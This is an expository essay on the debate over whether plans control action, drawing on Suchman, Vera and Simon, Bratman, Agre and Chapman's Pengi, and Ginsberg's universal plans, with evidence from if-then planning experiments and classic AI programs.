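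Schmidt also describes people who adopted formal procedures because improvising had failed. Programmers at Foss Electric, a Danish maker of measuring instruments, were used to working alone or in pairs. In one large project, eleven of them had to write a single system that grew to about 200,000 lines of code. They could no longer keep track of the project by sharing offices and holding meetings, and at the worst point they almost abandoned their goals for the software. They recovered after introducing a standard form for reporting faults and rules about who would deal with them. They introduced other measures at the same time, so we cannot tell how much the form contributed. Still, the case supports Schmidt's warning against generalising from small groups, which can settle most things by talking, to large organisations that cannot.

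### Giving people a plan

Checklists and production cards are plans that organisations give to their members, and people might treat their own plans differently. People tend to do what they say they intend to do, with a correlation of about 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour pooled across 422 studies. But this could mean that people are good at predicting their own behaviour. To test whether planning itself changes behaviour, an experiment has to give two groups the same goal and have only one of them make a plan for it.

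Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on one small kind of plan, the "implementation intention" or if-then plan. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) contrast it with a goal, which specifies only a desired result. A student who wants to eat better might decide that if it is lunchtime at university, she will eat an apple instead of crisps. Her plan names a situation she will recognise and what she will do in it. Gollwitzer and Oettingen say that forming the plan creates a strong mental link between the two, so that the situation itself sets off the action.

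The newest analysis is *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026). It included only randomised trials in which the control group was encouraged to eat more fruit or vegetables but got no help forming if-then plans. The plans also had to link a clear cue to a specific response. Twelve comparisons met these criteria, covering 2,399 adults followed for between one week and two years. The planners reported eating 0.29 portions a day more than the controls (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48). A portion is about 80 grams, so the average difference was about 23 grams a day.

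All twelve comparisons relied on what people said they had eaten. This weakness is more serious than usual here, because Suchman holds that people tidy their accounts of their actions to fit a plan. Someone who has written down a plan to eat an apple at lunch may well remember eating more apples than she did. Researchers had encouraged both groups to eat well, so both had reason to exaggerate, but only the planners had a written plan that could shape their memories.

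Other analyses cover a wider range of goals. They usually report an effect size called *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average of planners − average of controls) / standard deviation

Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 analysis of 94 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, which found an effect size (*d*) of 0.65. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means the average planner does better than about 74% of the control group. A *d* of 0.2 would mean about 58%.

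Later estimates are mostly lower. Melum and Martiny-Huenger list three successive analyses of healthy eating that found effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, although these included looser kinds of plan as well as if-then plans. The last figure fell to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often. They also report a much larger recent analysis of 642 comparisons across many kinds of goal. The effect was 0.43 in the 373 comparisons identifiable as tests of true if-then plans, but they suspect that these were mostly laboratory experiments in which the researchers supplied the plan. Effects in that analysis were larger when people strongly wanted the goal and had rehearsed their plan.

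The results of studies of children are similarly uncertain. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an average effect of 0.31. The average drops to 0.18 without some small studies that had unusually large effects, but rises to 0.52 without the studies at high risk of bias. The outcomes included executive functions, such as resisting an impulse, which researchers often test directly instead of asking children what they remember doing. Children remembering their behavior too favorably is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

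Forming a plan does seem to change what people do, though probably by less than the early research suggested. But the plans in these experiments are very different from those in the planning model. An if-then plan is closer to a single line of the box robot's policy, "if the door is closed and the gripper is empty, open the door", than to a sequence of steps. The student still has to notice that it is lunchtime and find an apple. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that plans cause nothing, but they do not show that people work out long sequences of actions and carry them out.

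### Looking ahead in a board game

Board games are a better place to look for such sequences. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They built a computer model that searches through possible moves and replies, judging each position by simple features such as unfinished rows. They fitted the model to people's moves to estimate how far ahead each player was looking. They also used it to predict how long players would take and where on the board they would look, which makes it a more credible description of how people played. Stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of mobile app games.

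Nobody observed this depth directly, and a different model might give different numbers. Board games also suit planning unusually well, because the rules are fixed, the whole position is visible and only the opponent can cause a surprise. Even so, a player who has thought several moves ahead makes only one of them before the opponent replies. She then has to look at the board again and may drop the rest of her plan. The plan can therefore affect her current move without settling later ones.

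The evidence as a whole favours reading "plans are resources" to mean that plans influence action without determining it. The forklift driver could pocket a card, but on most days production followed the cards. The experiments on if-then plans are the strongest evidence against the claim that plans cause nothing, because researchers chose at random who would make a plan. However, those people planned because they were asked to, so the experiments do not show how often people plan unprompted. Suchman could still be right that much everyday activity goes on without planning.

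## Whether plans control action

In her 1987 book, Suchman uses the example of a canoeist to show how little a plan guides people once they start to act. Before running a set of rapids, a canoeist will often sit above them and plan a route, such as keeping left, passing between two large rocks, then paddling hard to the right to avoid the next group. But when she has to handle the boat and respond to the currents, Suchman writes, she will "effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on her skills.

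Vera and Simon quote this passage in their 1993 paper and find it hard to believe. (Suchman had criticised Simon and Allen Newell's work on problem solving, among other research.) Vera and Simon think that a canoeist who is likely to have to abandon her plan would be foolish to set out, because she could go over a waterfall or split her head on a rock. They add that stunt performers often say 99% of the work in a stunt is planning. They accept that expert canoeists sometimes have to abandon their plans, and that some die.

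On the same page, Suchman also says that the plan in her example is there to orient the canoeist, so that she can get into the best position to use her skills. *Lessons from Lucy Suchman* reproduces part of this sentence. Vera and Simon mention the point only in a footnote, as a retreat from her stronger language, and call her discussion contradictory at best.

Even so, Suchman seems to understate the plan's role. In her example, the canoeist turns right partway down the rapids. If she would have turned anyway on seeing the second group of rocks from the water, the plan made no difference to the turn. But if a drop in the river hides those rocks until it is too late to avoid them, she turns because of what she decided on the bank, and a canoeist whose plan did not include the turn would have hit them.

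### Strategies, skills and awareness

Vera and Simon argue that most plans are strategies that select each action using current information about the situation, rather than fixed sequences of actions. A good plan for canoeing through rapids includes an approximate path, as broad as the river allows, and ways of recovering when the canoe leaves it. Avoiding an obstacle takes priority over following the path, and once the canoeist is clear, she aims to return to the path. Vera and Simon think the most important property of such a plan is that it minimizes the emergencies in which she has to improvise, and they compare it to defensive driving.

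They also argue that people can do much of this planning long in advance. Pilots practise in simulators partly because they can meet a greater variety of situations there than in a real aircraft. A pilot who has rehearsed an engine failure has less to work out if one happens, but she still needs the strategy she learned.

Vera and Simon hold that practised skills, such as those Suchman's canoeist falls back on, are themselves sets of stored rules, which they call productions. Each production links a condition to an action, for example "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". A learner has to search consciously for the right response. With practice she recognises the cue and responds automatically, but on their view she is still using symbols stored in memory.

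The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had objected that such a rule works only if it fully specifies the situations to which it applies. If the road forks, with one branch curving left and the other going straight, the rule about curves does not specify which branch the driver should follow. Vera and Simon answer that other rules direct her attention and so determine what counts as "the road". They admit that recognising a curve requires elaborate processing, which AI researchers had reproduced only with great difficulty. The rule can be short because perception does most of the processing before the rule applies, and Suchman thought that this processing most needed explaining.

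Drivers are not normally aware of following any rule about curves. Vera and Simon reply that awareness is irrelevant to whether the mind represents something. For instance, people know whom they have recognised without knowing which features they relied on.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the smooth feel of skilled action that no rules are involved, but it doesn't show that rules are involved. As positive evidence, Vera and Simon cite 35 years of work on programs of this kind that successfully simulated human thinking on many tasks. Such programs show that stored rules could produce the behaviour, but people might produce it in some other way.

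### A puzzle solved with and without a plan

Their clearest demonstration uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller towards the top. The player must move the stack from peg A to peg C, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

One program solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by breaking the goal into subgoals. To move three disks to peg C, it first moves the top two to B, then the large disk to C, then the two from B to C. It breaks up each two-disk problem in the same way. The program keeps a list of unmet goals and works through them without checking the pegs.

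A second program keeps no such list. Before each move it finds the largest disk that is not yet on C. If it cannot move that disk to C, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move it to the remaining peg. If something blocks that disk too, it applies the same rule again.

| Largest disk not on C | What is in the way | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Medium, which has the small disk on top of it | Small to C |
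| Large | Medium | Medium to B |
| Large | Small | Small to B |
| Large | Nothing | Large to C |
| Medium | Small | Small to A |
| Medium | Nothing | Medium to C |
| Small | Nothing | Small to C |

If nobody interferes, both programs make the same seven moves. Suppose that after the third move, when peg C is empty, somebody puts the small disk there. The first program goes on to its next goal and tries to put the large disk on top of the small one, which the rules forbid. The second detects that the small disk is in the way, returns it to B and continues.

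People use both methods to solve the puzzle. Vera and Simon report that newcomers often use some version of the second, but as they improve they tend to plan the movement of whole stacks and remember those plans. This is the reverse of Suchman's account of driving, in which deliberation disappears as skill increases. Many people also number the disks from small to large and learn the order in which they move (1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 for three disks). People discover this strategy for themselves more often than any other, but it is very easy to disrupt. A person reciting the numbers is following a plan much as a program would, and this works because nothing in the puzzle moves by itself.

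Vera and Simon recount that the psychologist Jill Larkin observed people making coffee and recorded 100 errors. In 70 of them, the equipment hid something important, such as whether the coffee pot was already full. Someone who kept an accurate mental record of each step would not have needed to see inside the pot. At least some of the time, these people were apparently relying on what they could see to decide what to do next.

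### What Vera and Simon concede

A strategy that selects each action from current information is a policy, like the box robot's rules for open and closed doors. Vera and Simon have therefore given up the idea that a plan is a sequence that the agent settles beforehand and then carries out. They say that the symbolic approach never depended on this idea, and they quote Simon's 1969 suggestion that most of the complexity of human behaviour may come from the environment. Their claim is accurate for Simon but less so for the programs that Suchman criticised, since Shakey's planner did produce sequences of steps.

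Their use of "plan" is also unclear. When they discuss the canoe, they count strategies as plans. But when they introduce the Tower of Hanoi, they say that a system is doing little or no planning if it holds neither an explicit plan of action nor an elaborate set of goals in memory. The second program holds only its current goal, so it would be doing little or no planning by this description, even though its strategy would count as a plan in the canoe discussion.

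The canoeist's route is clearly a plan, because she worked it out for this river before getting into the water. It would still be a plan if she added instructions for what to do when the current pushed her off course. A driver's habit of turning when the road turns is different, because it applies to every road and the driver did not form it to reach any particular place. If we also call this habit a plan, almost any regular behaviour will qualify, and the claim that plans control action becomes trivial.

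The second program also shows that an agent can reliably reach a goal without having worked out the steps, even when somebody interferes, so the lack of a plan is not evidence that an agent has no goal.

Suchman's thesis contains an objection to strategies of this sort, aimed at the "scripts" of Roger Schank and Robert Abelson. They thought that people store a standard sequence of actions for each familiar situation, such as eating in a restaurant. Each script also includes typical obstacles and errors and their remedies, much as Vera and Simon's canoe plan includes ways of recovering. Suchman objects that any list of the relevant knowledge is partial, and that any rule researchers have for deciding what belongs on it depends on further unstated judgements.

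The objection is strong against anyone who thinks that stored rules could cover every case, but Vera and Simon do not think so. They say that a system will probably ignore surprises beyond its categories or behave inappropriately. An incomplete list of remedies can still be adequate for a canoeist if it covers most of what happens on the river.

### The replies in the same issue

Vera and Simon's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *Cognitive Science*, alongside replies from several people they had criticised. Philip Agre, who had written about plans with David Chapman, attacked their use of the word "symbol". Vera and Simon had applied it to Pengi, a program he and Chapman wrote to play a video game without planning ahead. Vera and Simon also thought that the activation of a single neuron could be a symbol. According to Michael Dawson's textbook chapter *Symbols and Situations*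 (LibreTexts), Agre complained that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right".

His complaint is about symbols, but it applies equally to plans. If an account of stored strategies fits a canoeist who keeps to her route, one who leaves it, and one who never had a route, then the behavior of these canoeists can't be evidence for the account.

In *Situated Action: A Neuropsychological Interpretation*, William Clancey (1993) denied that descriptions of people's goals, beliefs and strategies are stored in the brain and produce their behaviour. He accepted using such descriptions to model behaviour and thought them especially useful for teaching. He also stated that research on situated cognition does not reject the value of planning in everyday life. "We can model anything symbolically", he wrote, but he wanted to know what the models leave out.

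Drawing on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, Clancey proposed that the brain forms the structures that coordinate perception and movement during the activity itself, instead of retrieving stored rules and applying them. On this view, when the bow swings left, the canoeist's perception of the swing and her stroke would take shape together, without her looking up what to do. Clancey's criticism does not depend on this bold proposal, because a description can predict what someone does without resembling whatever makes her do it.

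Both papers discuss Navlab, a self-driving vehicle that Vera and Simon used as an example. In one version, a neural network learned to steer by matching camera images to a human driver's movements. When the vehicle had to choose a turn to reach its destination, a system with a map took over. This is rather like the canoeist, who plans which channel to take but relies on skill to handle the current. Clancey accepts that a symbolic model can control a vehicle like this in a stable environment, but says the network is clearly not the kind of mechanism Allen Newell and Simon described in 1972. Vera and Simon say in a footnote that they believe the network is symbolic too, but they decline to discuss it.

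Suchman published a five-page reply, *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). She had already warned in her thesis that making an action look planned afterwards "says more about the nature of our analyses" than about the action. For example, writing rules that fit every stroke in a film of the canoeist does not show that she was following those rules.

The two sides largely agree about behaviour. Both expect the canoeist to study the river, respond to the currents and sometimes depart from her route. Vera and Simon see no contradiction between saying that plans influence people and that much action under time pressure is situated. They and Suchman probably differ about how closely canoeists keep to their routes, and an observer could measure this by asking canoeists to draw a route before filming them.

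Clancey disagrees with Vera and Simon about mechanism. Suchman disagrees with them more about explanation, because she thinks a rule for turning does not explain how the canoeist recognises when to turn. Vera and Simon would accept a program that turns at the right moments as an explanation.

Slezak (1994) thought in *Situated Cognition* that the dispute was conceptual, and that the available evidence would look the same whichever approach was right. He criticised Vera and Simon for telling Clancey to "get out of the armchair", since experiments cannot settle a disagreement about what the central terms mean. But he agreed with them that the symbolic approach could easily absorb many of the supposedly radical claims about situated action.

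Slezak goes too far on plans. Moving one disk in the Tower of Hanoi is enough to distinguish a program that follows a stored sequence from one that checks the pegs, and a researcher could run the same test on a person. It is much harder to tell whether a policy consists of stored rules or arises in some other way, because either kind of policy would respond correctly to the moved disk. Reaction times, error patterns and brain studies might help distinguish them.

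### Plans as commitments

None of these writers says much about what it means to have decided on a plan. Vera and Simon point out that a chess master is not committed to the later moves she has considered, but a canoeist who has chosen the left channel has done more than consider it.

The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of plans around this difference in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), published the same year as Suchman's book. He says that desires influence conduct, whereas intentions control it. In one of his examples, a man would like a milkshake for lunch. This desire may influence what he orders, but he still has to weigh it against others, such as his wish to lose weight. If he decided that morning to have the milkshake and nothing unexpected has happened, he will normally just order it without reconsidering.

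Suchman holds that plans are partial, and in *Planning Agents* the philosopher John Pollock shows why they have to be. His plan for feeding his cat is to open a can, put the food in a bowl and set it in front of the cat. This won't work if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose or frightened by the dishwasher, and the list of exceptions is endless. People therefore look for plans that are likely to succeed and fill in the details later. Someone can decide to fly to Los Angeles before finding out when the flights leave, and can plan to do something "this afternoon" without choosing the minute.

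Pollock thinks it sensible to leave such things open, because every unnecessary commitment might get in the way of a later plan. Bratman puts more weight on the benefits of having settled something. In his theory, an intention does three jobs:

- It persists, so the person does not keep asking whether to go to Los Angeles.
- It rules out options, such as agreeing to a meeting in London on the same day.
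- It poses the next question, which in this case is how to get there.

Someone who has decided to go away sometime in August but has not chosen dates can still accept almost any invitation. But she cannot book a train, and her colleagues cannot plan around her absence.

Control in this sense is very different from a program's control over a computer. The man at lunch can still change his mind, and his intention does not specify how he will hold the glass. So Suchman can be right that a plan does not determine the details of an action, and Bratman that it settles what the person will do.

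### A booked trip and a better offer

Suppose that in January a woman books a week in Edinburgh for August. In June, a friend offers her a room in a cottage by the sea for the same week. The cottage might be slightly better, though she would have to think about it to be sure. She is travelling alone and can cancel everything for a full refund, so switching would not lose her money or break a promise to anyone else.

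If her plan is a resource, she may consult it when deciding what to do. This is true but uninformative, because it fits equally well with her going to Edinburgh or to the cottage. If the plan is a commitment, she will probably say that she is away that week and think no more about it. Between January and June she will also have turned down other things for that week and started looking at trains. She might still reconsider for something much more important, such as a close friend's wedding. Bratman's account therefore predicts more, which makes it easier to prove wrong.

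Bratman argues that it can be rational to turn down something that might be better, because people have limited time to think and need to build other arrangements on what they have already decided. Suppose that properly rethinking the week costs the woman £30 worth of time and trouble, and that one offer in ten turns out to be better, by £100 on average. Rethinking every offer would cost her £30 each time for an average gain of £10. She does better if she habitually leaves the matter closed, even if she sometimes misses a week she would have preferred.

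This defence depends on the comparison being hard. If she can see at a glance that the cottage is better, and nothing else depends on Edinburgh, she has no good reason to refuse. Bratman does not think that deciding to do something is an extra reason to do it, since people could then make a foolish choice reasonable just by making it. His theory explains why she might reasonably not reconsider her plan, but if she does reconsider, her earlier decision is no reason to prefer Edinburgh.

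Suchman could reply that the example removes most of what normally keeps people to their plans. Real travellers have non-refundable tickets and companions who have taken the week off work, and a written, shared plan is the kind of artifact she later proposed to study. These surely explain much of people's persistence. To find out how much remains without them, a researcher could have one group choose between two trips, then slightly improve the trip each person rejected. A second group would see only the improved pair. If people in the first group kept to their choice more often than people in the second group chose the same trip, the earlier decision would seem to have had an effect, though they might simply have grown fonder of what they had chosen.

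For a canoeist, committing to a route can matter more than choosing the best one. If a rock in midstream has an equally good gap on either side, a canoeist whose only rule is to steer for the nearer gap may turn left, then right, as the current pushes her back and forth, until she hits the rock. If she chooses the left gap before setting out and keeps steering for it, she is much more likely to get through, though she still has to improvise every stroke. A policy could produce the same behaviour, but only if it took account of the gap she had already chosen as well as the canoe's position.

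## Using a plan without executing it

A canoeist who has chosen the left gap still has to recognise it when she gets there, and her plan does not describe how. Agre and Chapman thought that using a plan consisted largely of this kind of recognition. They preferred a view they called plan as communication, in which using a plan is like interpreting instructions given in ordinary language. They rejected plan as program, in which using a plan means mechanically executing it.

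Suchman had introduced them to ethnomethodology, and they adopted her idea that a plan is a resource. They treated it like a scratch pad, a string tied round a finger or the agent's feelings, any of which may help someone decide what to do. But because they were also programmers, they had to go beyond saying that plans do not determine action and build something that acted sensibly without executing a plan.

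### Four objections to plans as programs

The kind of plan they rejected consists of basic actions, such as PUT-ON(A, B), which puts block A on block B. The executive carries out these actions in order and has no information about blocks except what the plan contains.

Finding a plan like this can take too long. A robot with ten possible actions has a million sequences of six steps to choose from, and ten billion sequences of ten. Working backwards from the goal avoids trying them all. But in 1987 Chapman proved discouraging results about how much work planners must do in general, and these get worse quickly as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. A robot's everyday problems could still be easier than the general case.

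Unpredictable events are a more practical difficulty. By 1988 most researchers accepted that a robot could not follow a plan blindly, and many had the executive return control to the planner whenever something went wrong. Agre and Chapman compare this to waiting until your car hits something before you steer. Checking each action's preconditions does not solve the problem either. Putting on trousers over shoes may well violate no precondition, but it is not usually sensible.

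An executive with so little information also needs very detailed plans, so the planner has to decide in advance many things that would be easier to decide during execution. One remedy is a library of ready-made subplans, such as "walk to the kitchen", each guaranteed to achieve a specified result. The planner can then ignore the details, but somebody has to write subplans that achieve those results whatever obstacles are in the way.

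The last objection is that a plan does not link its words to the things in front of the agent. PUT-ON(A, B) is useful only if the robot can tell which block is A. This would be easy if every object had a bar code, but finding your suitcase at an airport can take some work, and almost anything you know about suitcases might help. The plan does not do this work, and an executive cannot do it without knowledge of suitcases.

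The objections about surprises, detail and reference apply mainly to a stupid executive, so a planning researcher could reply by making the executive cleverer. Agre and Chapman would agree, and their example of a clever enough executive is a person following directions.

### Directions to the subway

Agre lived about three blocks from a Boston subway station, by a route that was hard to describe without a map. He and Chapman gave three people who did not know the area a single sentence of directions: go left outside the door and on to the end of the street, cross Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right, and the station will be on your left. All three found it without difficulty.

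The directions left out a great deal:

- Essex Street had no sign anywhere near the junction. This bothered the walkers, but they all crossed it correctly.
- "Left up the hill" meant a different street, the Avenue de Lafayette. They could work this out because only one hill was visible from the junction.
- To reach the avenue they first had to go a little to the right, round a fence.
- On the way to the "first right" they passed a car park and had to realise that its entrance did not count.

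The directions also depended on the walkers being able to cross a road, recognise a subway station and ask for help if they got lost. They even depended on the walkers leaving the route when they had good reason to, such as a pavement full of slush.

Agre and Chapman thought the list of such shared understandings was endless, which recalls Garfinkel's exercise with his students. The directions were still good. They described only the points where a stranger would not know what to do, so they were short enough to remember. They also affected where people went, because the same people would have gone somewhere else if told to turn right at the hill.

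Agre and Chapman found the same thing when they videotaped pairs of people playing arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left immediately, and neither player treated this as disobedience. She might not have reached the doorway yet, or might turn right first to kill a monster that would otherwise shoot her in the back. If there was no left turn but an obvious right one, she might assume her partner had said the wrong word.

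In all these cases one person made the plan and another used it. Agre and Chapman hypothesized that people use their own plans much as they use other people's, because children learn to collaborate through language before they make plans for themselves. This is plausible for a note on the fridge that its writer can no longer understand, but less plausible for the canoeist, who was looking at the left gap when she chose it.

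### Pengi and the final kick

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) accept that people often make and follow plans, but argue that people continually decide what to do now, whether or not they have a plan. Their program, also called Pengi, plays the video game Pengo on this principle.

Agre explains the rules of the game in his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988). The player controls a penguin among ice cubes and bees. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it. The penguin can attack only by kicking ice cubes, which slide in a straight line. The bees tend to move towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a player who sticks rigidly to a plan will usually lose.

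In Agre and Chapman's main example, no ice cube is in line with the bee, but if the penguin kicks a certain cube to the right, it will slide into a second cube and stop in line with the bee. The penguin can then walk round and kick it again. A planner would produce four steps: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go to the top of the cube, kick it. Pengi may well make the same four moves, but it does not store this list.

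The two systems make the final kick for different reasons. The executive kicks because its program counter, the number that records its place in the plan, has reached four. Pengi kicks because it detects a cube in line with a bee and nothing in between. Its own earlier kick put the cube there, but Pengi doesn't use that fact. The two systems therefore behave differently when something changes after the first kick.

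| After the first kick | Executive with the four-step plan | Pengi |
|---|---|---|
| The bee stays in line | Kicks, because step four is next | Kicks, because the cube and bee are in line |
| The bee flies away | Kicks anyway, or returns control to the planner if the plan included a check | Looks for something else to do |
| Another bee becomes an easier target | Continues with the plan | May attack that bee instead |

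More checks in the plan would help when the bee flies away, but not when another bee becomes an easier target. The executive would ignore that bee, just as it would walk past the pen outside the kitchen.

### Looking ahead without a plan

Pengi's first kick is harder to explain, because the kicked ice cube hits only another ice cube. Pengi has to anticipate where the first cube will stop, and it does this with visual markers, which are like fingers placed on parts of the screen. It can put one marker on a cube, move right until it meets something, and put a second marker there. With operations like this it can check that the path is clear, that the second cube will stop the first, and that the first will then be in line with the bee. It kicks the first cube so that it can then kick that cube at the bee.

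Pengi therefore looks ahead, although it stores no plan and runs no general simulation of the game. One researcher described Agre and Chapman as believing that complex activity needs no anticipation of the future. They corrected him in a footnote and blamed the misunderstanding on the extreme brevity of their papers. Agre says that Pengi also looks ahead in the sense that he and Chapman designed its tactics with an understanding of what tends to happen next, though that foresight was the designers'.

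Pengi also pursues the goals of killing some bees, avoiding others, getting next to useful cubes and winning the game. The circuit that chooses its moves has no memory of its own, except for a delay that keeps the previous moment's visual results available. The markers add a little more memory because they can follow objects as they move. Pengi therefore has a policy with a small amount of memory.

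Agre compares the method to making an omelette by repeatedly looking for something that needs doing and doing it. The cook does not need an ordered list of steps, because she cannot beat the eggs before she has cracked them. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a similar method in 1960, in which a program finds a difference between the current state and the goal and looks for an action to reduce it. Their program searched through imagined states, so it could go back if it chose badly, whereas a cook who cracks too many eggs cannot undo it.

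Pengi also bears on a difficulty that Agre found in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. The book conflates two accounts of plans, as he explains in Hammond, Agre and colleagues (1990), *Execution-time Response*. If people retrieve a whole plan and execute it, the plan explains why their behaviour is orderly but makes them almost completely inflexible. If they put the plan together as they go, they can adapt, but the plan no longer explains the order. In Pengi, the order comes from the interaction between a fairly simple circuit and the game.

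Agre argues that calling the circuit a plan would make the word so broad that it was almost useless. He and Chapman did begin by imagining common sequences of play, which they called routines, and the two-kick trick was one of them. But the program's behaviour supports his view, because it drops routines, interleaves them and combines them in useful ways that the two had not foreseen, which a stored sequence could not do.

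### The bee I am attacking

An ordinary planner for this game would give each bee a name, such as BEE-34 or BEE-35, and track its location. Pengi uses representations such as "the bee I am attacking", which can apply to one bee now and another a minute later. Agre called this deictic representation, after linguists' word for expressions like "this" and "here". Such representations pick out things by their relation to the agent and their role in what the agent is doing.

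The main advantage is that Pengi does not have to learn or store anything separately for each bee. A rule for what to do when the bee it is attacking runs away applies to any bee in that role. A planner with named bees could do the same with a general rule about any bee *x*, but it would then have to work out which bee *x* was, a step that Pengi's circuit has no machinery for and does not need.

Agre also gives an example of how representing things by their roles can go wrong. He was reading a newspaper at an outdoor café and put his coffee mug on it to stop it from blowing away. When he later picked up the mug to take a sip, the newspaper started to blow away. The same mug was both the cup he was drinking from and the paperweight, and he had failed to connect the two.

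For the same reason, Pengi would have trouble tracking one especially dangerous bee among several that looked alike. Agre replies that people find this nearly impossible too. When they need to track one object among many similar ones, they mark it or put it somewhere special. This is a fair point about video games, but parents do keep track of their own child in a crowded playground.

Vera and Simon saw nothing new here. They considered "the bee that is chasing me" an ordinary symbol that stands for any bee doing the chasing. The rule about the largest disk not yet on the goal peg in their own Tower of Hanoi program works the same way. If such phrases were not symbols, they argued, words like "this" and "she" would not be symbols either. They added that Vera and two colleagues had written a program to play *Super Mario Bros. 3* that used representations such as "closest enemy" and was built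 on a standard symbolic system.

Agre anticipated part of this in his thesis, which considers whether his representations are just variables. He says a variable relates two things inside the machine, a name and its current value. "The bee I am attacking" relates the agent to a bee on the screen, and it works only as long as Pengi keeps track of that bee. This distinction would probably not persuade Vera and Simon, since they also think perception connects symbols to the world.

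Vera and Simon seem to be right that Pengi represents things, since Agre calls his own idea a theory of representation. They had some reason to think that Agre and Chapman rejected representation altogether, because Chapman wrote in 1989 that it "mostly just gets in the way" in concrete activity. But even if Pengi is a symbol system, it still has no plan, because it chooses each kick without consulting a list of steps. The *Mario* program suggests that Pengi's way of picking out objects is useful whatever we call it.

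Vera and Simon's doubts about the game itself are more damaging. The player controls only one penguin and can see the whole board, so Pengi never has to coordinate with anyone or deal with something out of sight. They also say that Pengi needs rules in advance for every possible state of the game.

### A table for every situation

That last complaint resembles a more formal argument about "universal plans", a term that the planning researcher Marcel Schoppers introduced in 1987. A universal plan is a table that gives an action for every situation an agent might meet. The agent looks at the world, finds the matching row and takes the action listed there. Ginsberg argued in the 1989 article *Universal Planning* that such tables would be far too big.

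If an agent describes its situation by *n* yes-or-no features, the table needs 2ⁿ rows, because each new feature doubles the number of combinations. With 20 features, it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, which a computer can easily store. With 100 features, it has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that read a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to read them all.

Nobody would really store a table row by row, so Ginsberg asked how far a circuit could compress it. A circuit consists of gates, each of which combines two inputs into one output. For a table that only says whether to act or not, he compared two numbers:

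number of possible tables = 2^(2ⁿ)

number of circuits with *g* gates ≤ 16ᵍ × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1)

There are 16 kinds of gate, and each connection can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. For 20 features, there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables, but circuits of 30,000 gates can produce fewer than 2^1,013,000 of them. Almost every table therefore needs a circuit with more than 30,000 gates, and each extra feature roughly doubles the number of gates required.

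Ginsberg counted Pengi as an approximate universal plan, meaning that it sometimes gives the wrong action. He thought this was reasonable for a video game, but not for tasks where an agent should be able to do better by thinking harder. He imagined trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving them. After a while, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. It is hard to believe that anyone would have put these actions in the plan's table beforehand.

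In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, a reply in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that Ginsberg's argument is about arbitrary tables. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because most of those images never occur and the rest have a lot in common. Chapman thought the same was true of everyday activity.

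The box robot's policy needs four features: where the robot is, where the box is, whether the door is open and whether the gripper is full. These give a table of 16 rows, which six short rules cover. If we add sixteen sensors for things like the colour of the carpet, the table grows to 1,048,576 rows, but the same six rules cover it.

Chapman also answered that Pengi is not a table of this kind, because its markers let it act differently on the same sensor readings. He demonstrated both points with a program called Blockhead. Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 362,880 possible starting arrangements. Blockhead solved a harder version, in which it had to copy any stack it was shown.

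Blockhead does this by putting a marker on the bottom block of the stack and finding another block with the same letter. If anything is on top of that block, Blockhead moves it to the table. It then puts the block in place, moves the marker up one and repeats. It never records the whole arrangement, because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and the circuit that made its decisions had 152 gates.

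Much of the work takes place in Blockhead's visual system, which Chapman simulated by giving it direct access to the blocks' positions. Ginsberg had already complained that Nils Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem only by inventing sensors for it, such as one that detected how much of the word was complete. Blockhead does better, because most of its visual operations would be useful for other tasks. The exception is reading letters, and Chapman notes that the blocks could have colours instead.

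The example therefore answers Ginsberg's claim about size but not his point about the baby, because Chapman had worked out how to stack the blocks himself before he built the circuit. Ginsberg's conclusion was also more moderate than his title, "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea". He accepted that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, and argued only that it must then either replan when something else happens or remain limited by what its designers thought of.

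Chapman's reply also weakens one of his own arguments. He writes that he sympathises with Ginsberg's reasoning because he had used similar reasoning against planning. But if the world's regularity can make an impossibly large table manageable, it can do the same for an impossibly large search. Ginsberg also thought planning was feasible only because the world is fairly predictable. The objection that planning takes too long is therefore weaker than the objection that a plan does not explain how the agent finds the things it mentions.

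### What Pengi could not do

Agre judged Pengi a little better at the game than he was, meaning it won occasionally. Chapman was a much better player and used some tactics too subtle for the two of them to describe, let alone build in. They had only partly finished the circuit, and it regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for. Pengi's simulated visual system took information from inside the game, so the program did not have to interpret a real image.

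Chapman thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it could play only one game, did not improve with practice and could not recognize certain kinds of new situation. Agre added that if the bees had changed their tactics substantially, Pengi could not have formed the new representations it would need. It also couldn't deal with anything behind it, because that situation never arose. Agre did not claim that Pengi's circuit would be enough for making breakfast.

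Pengi could not use a plan either. Agre and Chapman said that many activities require plans, and that in a harder version of the game Pengi might sometimes have to consult one. Chapman expected that attaching an ordinary planner would combine the worst features of both approaches. He wanted a program that could use a plan the way the walkers in Boston had used their directions.

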